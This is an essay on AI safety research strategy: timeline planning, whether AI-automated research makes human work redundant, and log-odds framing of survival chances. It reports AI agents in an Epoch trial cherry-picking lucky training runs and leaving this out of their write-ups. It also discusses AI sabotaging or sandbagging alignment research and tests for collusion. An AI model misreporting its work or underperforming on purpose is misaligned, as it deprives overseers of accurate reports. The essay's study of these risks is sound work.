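The passage of time has also changed the comparison. The end of 2027 was nearly two years away when they wrote, and is now about 13 months away. They thought work against takeover had the most leverage if AI was two to ten years off. The 2027 scenario also no longer leaves enough time for an 18-month project, as it did in January.

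### Filling in the table for one person

In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, Ryan Kidd asks newcomers to do this sort of multiplication themselves, with one plan each for 2027, 2032 and 2042. Here is how the doctoral student working on deception detection might do it, using invented probabilities and units of good.

| Plan, and the date it is for | 2027 (30%) | 2032 (45%) | 2042 (25%) | Score on its own date | Score on all dates |
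|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now for a monitoring project (2027) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Finish the thesis, then join a safety team (2032) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Finish the thesis, then build a university group (2042) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

If the student multiplies each plan's effect on its own date by the probability of that date, finishing the thesis and joining a safety team scores highest. But the monitoring project would still be useful if AI arrived later, and leaving now scores highest when the student counts every date. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore fill in all nine cells. Kidd's "~" allows for this, since he suggests blending the plans and notes that some research for short timelines also prepares people for long ones.

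One of Kidd's readers thought arrival would most likely come within five years and asked why he hadn't used earlier dates. Kidd replied that his were a sensible default and that people could choose others. Another reader thought newcomers overestimate how long they need before they can contribute. This reader had seen a few do useful work in their first year, mostly people with a background in machine learning. If so, the top-left number in the table should be higher, which would strengthen the case for leaving now.

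Someone who plans as though a date were certain also has no reason to choose work that would improve the estimates. A student might learn from an internship that scores badly in the table whether the 6 for joining a safety team should have been a 1. Kidd tells people to revisit their plans often, but a reader pointed out that this helps little if the plan produces no new evidence.

One reader imagined a person who would have eight times the impact if timelines are long but thinks short timelines are seven times as likely. Multiplying impact by probability slightly favours planning for long timelines, but the person would then go to work every day on an assumption they think is probably false. The reader worried that the strain could make the work worse. This is a good reason to plan for the more likely date when the two plans are almost equally good, but a weaker one when one plan is several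 times better.

The same reader asked what would happen if everyone followed the rule. Many newcomers might score highest by taking a doctorate, and the field would produce less research in the meantime. Kidd had raised the question himself without answering it.

### Dividing the dates among people

In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord argues for spreading the work across the whole field. He thinks well-informed experts disagree too widely for anyone to be confident in short or long timelines. Even Kokotajlo's distribution at the time put 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on later ones, so planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

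Ord compares planning for an uncertain arrival date to living near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case of an early eruption. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, so that it doesn't waste the extra years if the eruption comes late.

Ord accepts that early dates deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify, since society is least prepared for them. But slow projects can grow very large. Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to help people donate much of their income, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. If AI takes until 2035, there may also be different leading companies, a strong Chinese chip industry and enough unemployment to make slowing AI popular with voters. Ord therefore advises people planning for late dates to consider policies that look hopeless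 today, and to be less willing to compromise their principles to please whoever is in power.

Ord thinks the field as a whole should cover every plausible date while each person specialises. He thinks people who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior post over a decade should take it. He suspects that the safety community is betting on early AI, not just hedging against it, though he admits that the full range of its work is hard to know. In Multiplier, Levin isn't sure that the present mix is far from what the leverage-weighted numbers imply. Delaney suggests counting how much effort goes to each date, which would do more to settle the question than another argument about leverage.

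Delaney would assign people to arrival dates mainly by position and career stage, even if their forecasts were identical. Staff at the leading AI companies and in key government jobs would concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. For example, an engineer might do 6 units of good by preparing for an early date or 8 by preparing for a late one, while a student might do 1 or 8. If the field needs someone on each date, the engineer should take the early one, because the engineer gives up only 2 units by doing so and the student would give up 7.

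Delaney tentatively suggests that people who want a single planning date use the 30th percentile of their timeline, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is around the end of 2028 on the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord discussed, which has a median of 2030, and in the early 2030s on Ord's own timeline, which has a median of 2038. Delaney calls the shortcut very simplistic, because in principle people should weigh what they could do on every date.

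A reader wanted something more systematic, a grid with types of work as rows, arrival dates as columns and a rough leverage score in each cell. Delaney's examples would fill in a few rows. Policy work inside AI companies can matter even on very short timelines, and work on American government policy matters on nearly all timelines. Work on Chinese domestic policy matters more on medium and long ones. Any type of work that scored well for every date would be a safe choice for someone with no idea when AI will arrive.

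### How far the evidence of autumn 2026 weakens late plans

Because METR estimated in November that AI is already speeding up AI research, some people now think most plans that depend on a late arrival should be dropped. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, gives a median arrival date for superintelligence of perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. Avoiding catastrophe may then require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months, and Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work that is unlikely to pay off by then. Jurkovic proposes that they instead press AI companies to slow down voluntarily, lobby California's government and, if a far more serious AI incident occurs, lobby Washington. Technical researchers outside the companies would measure AI progress and look for evidence of danger, and some people would keep working on alignment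 in case superintelligence comes soon.

Häggström (2026) reports in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, considers an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months plausible, though he stresses that timelines are highly uncertain. Recent forecasting records give such warnings some support. Todd found that people would have forecast the previous 18 months pretty well by assuming that whatever AI company leaders predicted for the next six months would happen in six to 18 months.

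Leverage magnifies the effect of such a shift. If early arrival offers three times the leverage of late arrival, someone who gives it a 20% chance should still plan for the later date, because probability multiplied by leverage is 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 for late. At 50%, the figures are 1.5 and 0.5, which favors the early date. The two are equal at 25%, so someone who was close to that estimate in the summer could reasonably have changed plans in November without coming to think early arrival likely.

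Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also shortened his timelines but drew a more cautious lesson. He puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He considers it a bad plan to count on having time beyond 2027, and equally bad to stake everything on 2027 with no fallback if AI takes longer. A plan built around one date may soon be outdated, since the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts often in 2026.

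The earliest forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though some of the forecasters are arguing for a slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects an international agreement would be necessary. If governments reached one, researchers would again have years to work on alignment, and work that now looks too slow could be very valuable.

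In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) favours preparing for both a pause and a continued race. He wants people to work as hard as possible for a global pause, ideally lasting decades, and to develop the technology to verify it. In case the race continues, he also wants safety-minded companies to be in the lead, with good alignment teams ready to use any extra months this gives them. People who train for the 2040s in the hope of a pause still depend on somebody securing one soon, so the possibility of a pause is a better reason to put a few people on slow projects than to move the whole field to them.

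How much the news should change someone's plan depends on what they could do in the next year. With the invented figures above, the engineer should prepare for early arrival once its probability passes 57%, and the student only once it passes 89%. So a forecaster who agreed with Jurkovic about 2028 could still sensibly tell the student to stay in school.

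## Will later AI make today's research redundant?

A researcher who plans for the right arrival date and finishes well before it can still change nothing if another research group, a safety team at an AI company or, before long, an AI system would have produced the same result in time.

### When other people would do the work anyway

If a rival group is four months behind the student in building a deception detector, and the student thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will arrive within a year, there is about a 7% chance that the head start matters. The student's detector is worth roughly a fifteenth of what it would be worth if nobody else were working on one. If the gap is one week, the chance that the head start matters is less than 0.5%.

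One safety researcher who looked back over a year of papers found that a second group had independently done much of the work in one of them and published a week later. Counting only that week's lead would slightly undervalue the first paper, because two teams seldom do exactly the same thing, and a company deciding whether to rely on a detector has more reason to trust a result that two groups reached separately.

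AI companies also have commercial reasons to solve some alignment problems. A coding model that cheats to pass tests, or an assistant that flatters a customer's bad plan, is a poor product as well as a warning sign. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects such problems to attract a lot of effort by default, because they get in the way of automating many kinds of valuable work. An outsider who works on them is competing with well-funded teams, and would probably make more difference on a problem that doesn't hurt any company's sales. The exception is a problem that the company solves well enough for customers but not for a system that could do catastrophic harm.

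### Does AI's work add to people's work or multiply it?

The bigger threat to the value of today's work is automated safety research, meaning safety research done largely by AI systems. If AI can soon do years of it in weeks, whatever people manage before then may hardly matter. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes people who say that most of the relevant work will happen at "crunch time", when AI does much of the research and little time is left. It then contrasts two ways in which the efforts of people and AI might combine:

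$$R_{\text{add}} = H + A \qquad\qquad R_{\text{mult}} = H \times A$$

R is the total amount of research, H is what people contribute and A is what AI contributes. Suppose people would normally do 10 units of groundwork, and extra effort now would raise that to 11.

| AI's contribution (A) | Extra research if the two add | Extra research if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 10% |
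| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

If today's groundwork and AI's later output add together, extra groundwork becomes negligible as AI's output grows, but if they multiply, 10% better groundwork still gives 10% more research at the end.

The essay goes further, and says that each point of understanding people gain today will be worth ten times as much at crunch time. That may be true of the quantity of research, but the chance of preventing a catastrophe probably doesn't rise in proportion to quantity. Cotton-Barratt assumed that it rises with the logarithm of the total work. On that assumption,

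$$\log(H \times A) = \log H + \log A$$

and a 10% improvement in H adds the same amount to the chance of success whether A is ten or a million. So the multiplicative model is a reason to think today's groundwork will keep its value, but a weak reason to think it will gain any.

A third possibility is that neither kind of work can substitute for the other. Thomas Kwa of METR has considered the case where everything a researcher does besides coding is a strict bottleneck. If that other work takes up half of a person's time, even instant, free coding can at most double their output. Beyond that point, more AI help with coding makes no difference, and output rises only if the person gets better or faster at the other half. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept his assumptions.

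Work fits the additive model if AI could later redo it from scratch. Examples are running a standard test on ten more models, labelling the features inside a network or writing a thousand prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Work fits the multiplicative model if it helps people direct AI or judge what it produces, such as finding a measure of deception that a model can't easily game. Most projects contain some of both. The student's measurements of how well a detector works on 2026 models will soon be out of date, and AI could repeat them in an afternoon. What the student learns about how detectors fail should last longer, because somebody will have to decide whether to believe an AI system's claim to have built a better detector.

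One reader of the essay gets useful answers from language models only on subjects the reader almost knows already, because the models usually give several convincing wrong answers first. The reader suggested that AI multiplies competence, and that competence can be negative. If so, AI will give more bad research to people who can't recognise it.

Another respondent accepted that people will supervise AI researchers but doubted that human expertise would limit progress for long. They thought safety would be the tighter limit, because a company can't use a more powerful AI until it can contain the damage the AI might do. They therefore thought it better to work on ways of overseeing AI, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning or restricting what it can do, which would let everyone use more powerful AI at the same risk of catastrophe. The objection was that nobody can measure this risk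 scientifically, so "the same risk" has no real meaning. The respondent then proposed calling the risk of two plans the same if the safety team is equally worried by both. This makes the phrase usable, but the approach then depends on the team's judgement, so people who understand the subject are still needed.

### Putting off work that will soon be cheap

Some safety researchers think that projects involving a lot of programming might finish sooner if they start later, because AI will have made coding faster. In the same way, a probe launched towards another star in 2040 might overtake one launched in 2025, because engines will have improved. One researcher made it a New Year's resolution for 2025 not to start a bigger project without a clear reason to do it now, and suggested assuming that the coding time a project needs will halve every year.

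In a hypothetical example, a project takes eight months of coding and four months of thinking. Someone who starts today finishes in 12 months. Someone who waits a year needs only four months of coding, which cuts the labour to eight months but delays completion until 20 months from now. Under the student's forecast, with the probability spread evenly between the dates it fixes, waiting lowers the chance of finishing before AI arrives from 80% to 70%. It still yields about 30% more per month of labour, provided the researcher has something equally useful to do during the year of waiting. If the chance of arrival is instead 50% within 12 months and 80% within 20, waiting yields 40% less per month of labour. Putting work off therefore suits people with moderately short timelines better than people with extremely short ones, who can't count on having enough time to benefit from faster coding.

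The researcher with the resolution tested it on their own papers from the previous year and judged that half had been mistimed. One studied attacks and defences on models that were already obsolete, and would have been cheaper and more relevant two years later. But working on the papers had also made the researcher better at research, which shelving the projects would not have done. Some work, such as a new research agenda or a policy proposal, also has to start early because it is useless until other people take it up, and that takes time.

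Another researcher worried that early AI would be able to do much of the work of spotting anomalies inside models, and that nobody would need that work to use early AI safely. If both are true, now is the wrong time to do it. It would be better to work on techniques for using early AI safely, and on problems that AI will find hard but whose solutions would let AI do further work. One such problem might be deciding what counts as a good explanation of a network's behaviour, because AI could then search for explanations that qualify. But the researcher acknowledged that people rarely find good concepts without running some experiments, and that forecasts of which research AI will automate first aren't reliable enough to rely on entirely. These are good reasons to change the mix of work rather than abandon experiments.

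### Handing unfinished theory to AI

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that some theoretical research is worth doing on short timelines even though people would need decades to make it practical. The usual example of such research is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to have goals and make decisions. Even a very incomplete research programme could be used to prompt future AIs that do research, setting out what to work on and why. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what matters. Nesov thinks this argument holds even for someone who gives long timelines almost no weight.

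The handover can fail if nobody tells the AI to take up the research. Nikola Jurkovic replied that the leaders of AI companies, or AI systems they defer to, will decide what their AI workforce studies, so a theory they don't respect probably won't be pursued. He argued that theorists should therefore spend much of their effort on earning credibility and developing a widely accepted account of how their work would help. He also thought they should stay on good terms with the companies, which may want to hire human experts to supervise large numbers of AIs doing research.

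A reader, johnswentworth, thought company leaders would hardly matter, because no company has much of a lead and new models soon go on sale. Theorists could therefore pay for the AI and direct it themselves, but they would need skill at getting good research out of it. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own projects once AI could do research. Thane Ruthenis added that if progress accelerates, being 90 days behind the companies could mean using AI as far behind theirs as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

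AI companies keep some models to themselves. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the data METR reviewed at Anthropic this autumn covered unreleased models as well as released ones. Outsiders can still do a great deal with public models, but a theorist would be taking a risk by depending on having the best AI when it matters most.

Another critic, Charbel-Raphaël, accepted that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but thought that short timelines make such research about a tenth as useful. Theory also takes time away from monitoring existing systems and from policy work. If today's theory points in the wrong direction, handing it to AI could entrench the mistake. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected some motivated reasoning by people already invested in the theory. The factor of ten is a guess, but even a smaller reduction would favor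 practical projects over theoretical ones in most cases.

Nesov's argument also justifies less theoretical work than it first appears to. If an AI doing the research needs a clear statement of the problem and some way to recognise a solution, five years of a theorist's work may help it little more than one year would. One reader came close to this point, arguing that if AI assistance is near, the most important things to produce are a method for verifying an approach and evidence about whether it can work at all. Someone with a half-built theory might therefore do better to spend a few months writing those down than to develop the theory further.

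### Preparing to use AI researchers

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, distinguishes two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people designed, such as generating test questions or labelling features inside a network. In research automation, AI also decides what to try and interprets the results. Hobbhahn thought in 2025 that a good deal of pipeline automation was already possible, but was much more sceptical about research automation.

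Before a new model comes out, a safety team building a monitoring pipeline might prepare tests of whether the model colludes with other AI systems or deliberately does badly on capability evaluations. The team would also prepare a procedure for generating realistic attacks. If the new model passed the tests, the team could immediately use it to monitor other AI systems and run the attacks. Each new model would then improve safety within days, because the team would already have built the tools.

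Hobbhahn expects AI that matches top safety researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. But if each AI system helps to make the next one safe, a head start of a few months is useful at every step, even if nobody needs the original tools by the end. The additive model leaves out this order of events, so on that model obsolescence would be a reason not to prepare.

Some preparations are also slow for reasons AI can't do much about. Improving physical security can take years, and so can changing how a company's staff think about risk. A method that needs a lot of computing power requires approval from executives who would like to use the chips for something else. Ryan Greenblatt has sketched a case he considers quite optimistic, in which AI makes research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another. That would be 13 years of work in two, but he thinks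 delays in putting the AI to use, among other difficulties, might waste half of it. Building the tools early would mainly help by reducing that waste.

As projects become easier to carry out, deciding what to do becomes a larger share of the work. Hobbhahn suggests that researchers in fields where many projects can run side by side should spend a meaningful part of their time writing detailed proposals to hand to AI later. This works much less well in fields where each discovery depends on the last, since nobody can write the later proposals yet. Researchers should also develop measures of success that stay reliable when AI writes thousands of proposals to score well on them, some of which may be dishonest.

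### Why AI's safety research may be hard to check

A large amount of research done by AI is worth little if people can't tell the good from the bad. Carlsmith separates three kinds of research by how people check them. The easiest to check is work on improving a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Ordinary experimental science is harder, because someone has to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments can settle many disagreements. The hardest is conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and forecasting, because people have to rely on thinking and arguing and can't run an experiment to settle who is right.

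Alignment needs three kinds of research. Some has results that can be measured, such as reducing how often a model cheats on tests. Some is ordinary science, such as studying what happens inside models. The third kind is largely conceptual, such as deciding which threats to worry about or whether a case for trusting a system is sound. Carlsmith doesn't think people have a strong record of judging conceptual work, since experts on conceptual questions keep disagreeing.

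Carlsmith proposes first building AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Following the researcher Jan Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP", after the minimum viable product that a start-up builds first. It should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and once it exists it can help with the remaining work. To get there, he would start by automating experimental alignment research and use it to test ways of checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could measure whether hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides helps a person correctly answer questions whose answers are already known.

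Carlsmith names several weak points in the plan. AI might exploit flaws in the way people grade its research, or tell them what they already believe. An AI secretly pursuing its own aims could sabotage its results or hide how capable it was. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to learn from. Even a successful alignment MVP might have too little time, or too few chips, to finish the job. Most of these problems would be less serious if people did more research on oversight now, so his argument supports some of today's work, though he predicts that AI will take over much of the rest.

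It also matters which fields AI speeds up first. One forecast scored five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research (work that makes AI more able) from one to ten on how readily AI could accelerate them. The scores reflected factors such as how clear the feedback is, how much of the work is routine, how much computing power it needs and how much companies want it done. Safety averaged 5.2 and capabilities 6.5. Alignment theory scored lowest, and building the software that turns models into agents scored highest. The author spent about a week on the forecast and admitted that the result depends heavily on how much weight each factor gets. One reader pointed out that the scores missed a possible slowdown in capabilities research. Once AI can reliably complete week-long tasks, testing whether a new version is better may take weeks.

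The case for calling today's safety research redundant is weaker if AI speeds up capabilities research long before it speeds up safety research. AI makes human work redundant only if it does the same work before the arrival date, and that date may come while people are still doing much of the safety work.

### What AI researchers could do in 2026

In March 2026, David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* predicted the order in which AI would take over alignment research. Carrying out fully specified experiments would come first, within 6 to 12 months for most purposes. Open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for a particular ability, would follow. Turning a vague worry into a precise question would take longer. AI might double people's speed at this by suggesting possibilities, but for at least 18 months people would still have to judge which one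 captured the worry. Africa expected decisions about which research is worth doing to come last. The prediction about specified experiments rested on strong benchmarks, but Africa found hardly any benchmarks for turning worries into questions.

Trials since then mostly fit this order, with AI doing best when a computer can score the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such successes, including agents that beat a human record for training a small language model quickly. It also lists an alignment research trial by Wen and colleagues. AI agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The agents did better than human researchers in a limited comparison. This is direct evidence that AI can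 do some safety research by itself. But people had already turned the problem into one a computer could score, and Africa expects that step to remain human longer than any other except strategy.

Kirgis and colleagues tested how AI agents do research without a score to guide them. They used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one about the personas that AI models take on and the other about a model that makes predictions from tables of data. For each paper, an AI agent received the research question but not the findings. It had six days, $3,000 of AI use, extra computing power for experiments and access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and clearly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

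The agents failed even though they proposed directions very close to those the human authors had taken. They dismissed these directions after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times. These reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the human graders made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In a repeat on one of the papers, an agent with a different model and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

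Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew the work was AI-written and may have preferred their own approach. These problems are unlikely to explain scores that low. The choice of models is a more important limit. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 and the repeat used GPT-5.6 Sol, and companies have released better models since.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested two models on a task with a measurable goal but no known way to reach it (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave the models 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked each to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch then compared their methods with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training.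 Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest ones. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Epoch's staff had to check every result even though the task had a numerical measure of success, so the trial also shows why Carlsmith worries about evaluation. Two newer models did better but still didn't match the human paper, which they had probably seen in training. The trial involved only one paper, however, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

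These failures don't contradict the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The trials left AI to work alone, whereas METR studied a company full of skilled people using AI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that AI had not yet carried out any major model-training task independently. The multiplicative model predicts a large speed-up in those conditions, with AI doing more of the engineering and people still deciding what to build. The speed-up doesn't prove the multiplicative model, because AI that only added a second company's worth of routine work could produce a similar one.

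METR's small team worked from 12 August to 29 October with internal test results, records of computing use, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica reports that including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4. Staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI. In quick internal polls, some put AI's effect as high as twelvefold, but METR gave those polls little weight. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusions.

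The index also covers tasks with clear right answers, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for safety research. Even if AI is doubling the pace of work that companies can score, it may be helping much less with the conceptual parts of alignment. That would fit the forecast that capabilities research will speed up first.

None of these limits is likely to last long. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the newest models still fall short on some research work. Epoch also tests AI on its own staff's regular tasks, which include planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported an average score of 65% for the two best models in October. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are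 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that these two newer models were still below the standard Epoch sets for employees. A researcher choosing a project for the next six months can reasonably count on judgement remaining scarce, but assuming the same for a three-year project would be risky.

### When people should stop

A researcher can stop doing a task by hand once checking AI's version takes less time than doing it. If an experiment takes a person ten days, and AI does it overnight but leaves three days of checking, using AI frees seven days for other work. With write-ups like those in Epoch's trial, checking might take longer than the experiment would have. Whether checking is faster will differ from task to task, so most researchers will probably change what they do several times before AI can replace them entirely.

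Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of automated alignment research. An alignment MVP doesn't have to lead to hand-off. AI could match the best experts and work at full speed while people read the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. As long as those people catch errors that AI would miss, their work isn't redundant, even if they produce almost none of the research.

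If human researchers stop too late, some of them waste their time, but if they stop too early, there could be nobody left to notice that the AI's research had gone wrong. It would be hard to reassemble a field of experts in the weeks that might remain. The field as a whole therefore has a strong reason to keep some people working past the point where most researchers seem unnecessary. Any one person has less reason to stay, since a few hundred reviewers might be enough and somebody else may be better at the job.

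## Arguments for working when success looks unlikely

A researcher can be confident that nobody else will do a piece of work and still expect it to fail. The best-known advice for researchers who expect to fail came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on alignment. On 1 April 2022 he published a post titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He thought that alignment was extremely hard and that nobody had a plan with a realistic chance of working, so humanity would very probably die. He suggested that people stop aiming at survival and instead help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

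In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer quotes some of Yudkowsky's examples of how humanity could die with more or less dignity. It would die with more dignity if somebody had warned the managers of the fatal AI project and the managers had found reasonable-sounding grounds to go ahead. It would die with a little less if people had tried to produce such a warning but had run out of time because the latest model's data came in a slightly different format, and with the least if nobody had even tried.

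Many readers couldn't tell how much of this was serious. The post appeared on April Fool's Day and ended with the question of whether it was all a joke. Its title seemed to announce that an organisation was giving up. A colleague at MIRI explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky approved, that only the title and the answer to that last question were jokes, and that the pessimism and the advice to anyone who shared it were sincere.

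The colleague added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and didn't require its staff to think in terms of dignity. Nor did everyone there put the chance of failure above 95%. In a survey the colleague had run a year earlier, five MIRI researchers put it at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five replies are weak evidence about the whole staff, but the lowest estimate leaves about a one-in-three chance of success, and people don't need a special theory of motivation to work at those odds. MIRI later changed course, ranking policy and communications above research in its 2024 strategy update.

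### Counting progress in log odds

Yudkowsky measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the log odds are the logarithm of p divided by the chance of failure:

$$L = \log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a base-2 logarithm, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds about one bit, because the odds slightly more than double, from 1:99 to 2:98. Raising it from 50% to 67% also adds one bit, because the odds double from 1:1 to 2:1, but the gain is 17 percentage points instead of one.

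| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

If the chance of survival is p, a small gain of Δ bits in the log-odds raises that chance by roughly 0.69 × p(1−p) × Δ. For a given Δ, the increase is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as survival becomes either hopeless or nearly certain.

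The measure gives pessimists a goal they can make visible progress toward. Someone who puts survival at 0.1% will find that almost any project leaves it at about 0.1%, and may conclude that all projects are equally pointless. Measured in bits, a project that doubles the chance clearly beats one that raises it by a tenth. One reader thought people might also be better at sensing which of two plans is more dignified than which is less likely to end in extinction. If so, dignity would be a useful guide even for someone who cares only about survival, but nobody has tested this.

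Bits also add up, since each one doubles the odds of success. If ten projects contribute one bit each, they raise a 0.1% chance to 51%, but if any one of them fails, the chance is only 34%. So a project that looks negligible alone may be worth 17 percentage points if the other nine succeed. But a person who says 0.1% has presumably already allowed for what everyone else is likely to do. Another reader pointed out that anyone who really expected a long run of gains should raise their estimate at once.

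### Where the measure misleads

If two plans have known chances of success, log odds and plain probability always rank them in the same order. The two measures can disagree when a plan's chance of success is uncertain. One commenter compared a plan that gives a 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that leaves the chance at either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability. The gamble is better because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But its log odds average −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the first plan, so someone who maximised average log odds would choose the first plan despite its lower chance of survival.

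The same arithmetic gives people a reason not to find things out. Before anyone knows how the gamble turned out, a 0.55% chance of survival scores −7.5 bits. Once they know, the score averages −8.3 bits across the possible outcomes. Finding out therefore lowers the score by 0.8 bits on average, even though the knowledge makes survival no less likely and might improve the next decision.

A reply in the same discussion defended log odds as a short-run guide by comparing them to a gambler's bankroll. A gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling it, because losing would leave nothing to bet. Similarly, researchers who expect more opportunities can sensibly pursue modest improvements and avoid ruin, as long as they remember that their real aim is to raise the probability of survival. On this view, log odds are useful for measuring progress between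 decisions but are a bad way to choose between gambles.

Measuring progress in log odds also undervalues work that helps only if a pessimist is wrong about the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher is 90% sure the chance of survival is 0.1% and otherwise thinks it is 30%. Project A adds one bit if the gloomy view is right and nothing if it is wrong. Project B adds half a bit, but only if the gloomy view is wrong. Project A averages 0.9 bits and project B 0.05, yet B adds 0.77 percentage points to the overall chance of survival and A adds 0.09. A pessimist who isn't certain should therefore put a good deal of effort into work that would help if the situation were better than it looks.

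*Success without dignity* is more hopeful about the situation itself. It argues that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. On this view, we are somewhere near the middle of the curve, where extra effort helps most.

Weighting a hopeful possibility by its probability is very different from assuming it is true. Yudkowsky worried about people who decide they are doomed if things are as they appear, and so feel free to adopt any optimistic belief that makes their plan work. One such assumption may be harmless, but a plan that needs three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being right, has only a 0.8% chance of fitting the real situation.

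### Changing the goal, keeping hope and making peace

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why Yudkowsky would rather change the goal than the belief. A person who thinks nothing will work may stop trying, even though some actions are still better than others. They could try to change their own psychology, which is hard. They could persuade themselves that success is likely, but beliefs support one another, so a false one leads to bad predictions and decisions elsewhere. Or they could aim to raise the log odds, which doesn't require changing their beliefs about the world. Pursuing the new goal can also lead to the wrong action, as the gambles above show, but the damage should be easier to contain.

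A reader defended this with the example of soldiers in a hopeless battle, who decide to fight to the last breath without believing that a miracle will save them. The example makes the attitude easy to recognise, but it also shows how a substitute goal can go wrong, because a soldier who has made that decision may miss a chance to retreat.

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted the strategy behind "dying with dignity" but disliked the slogan, which for most people suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. Ladish took an alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will lose by playing safely, so they work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as though one of them will come. They keep trying until the game is lost, even though they know defeat is likely.

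One objection is that, unlike card players, who know what is in the deck, people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe don't know all their outs, and some of the outs they think they have may not exist. A researcher who stakes everything on one out could ruin other outs without noticing. Another reader imagined a hundred people each playing to a different out and getting in one another's way. Ladish replied that he didn't know of any outs, but was working on things that an out would probably need and hoped somebody would find one. Read this way, the advice is close to what Yudkowsky already wanted people to do, and the choice between slogans depends mostly on which one gets a particular person to work.

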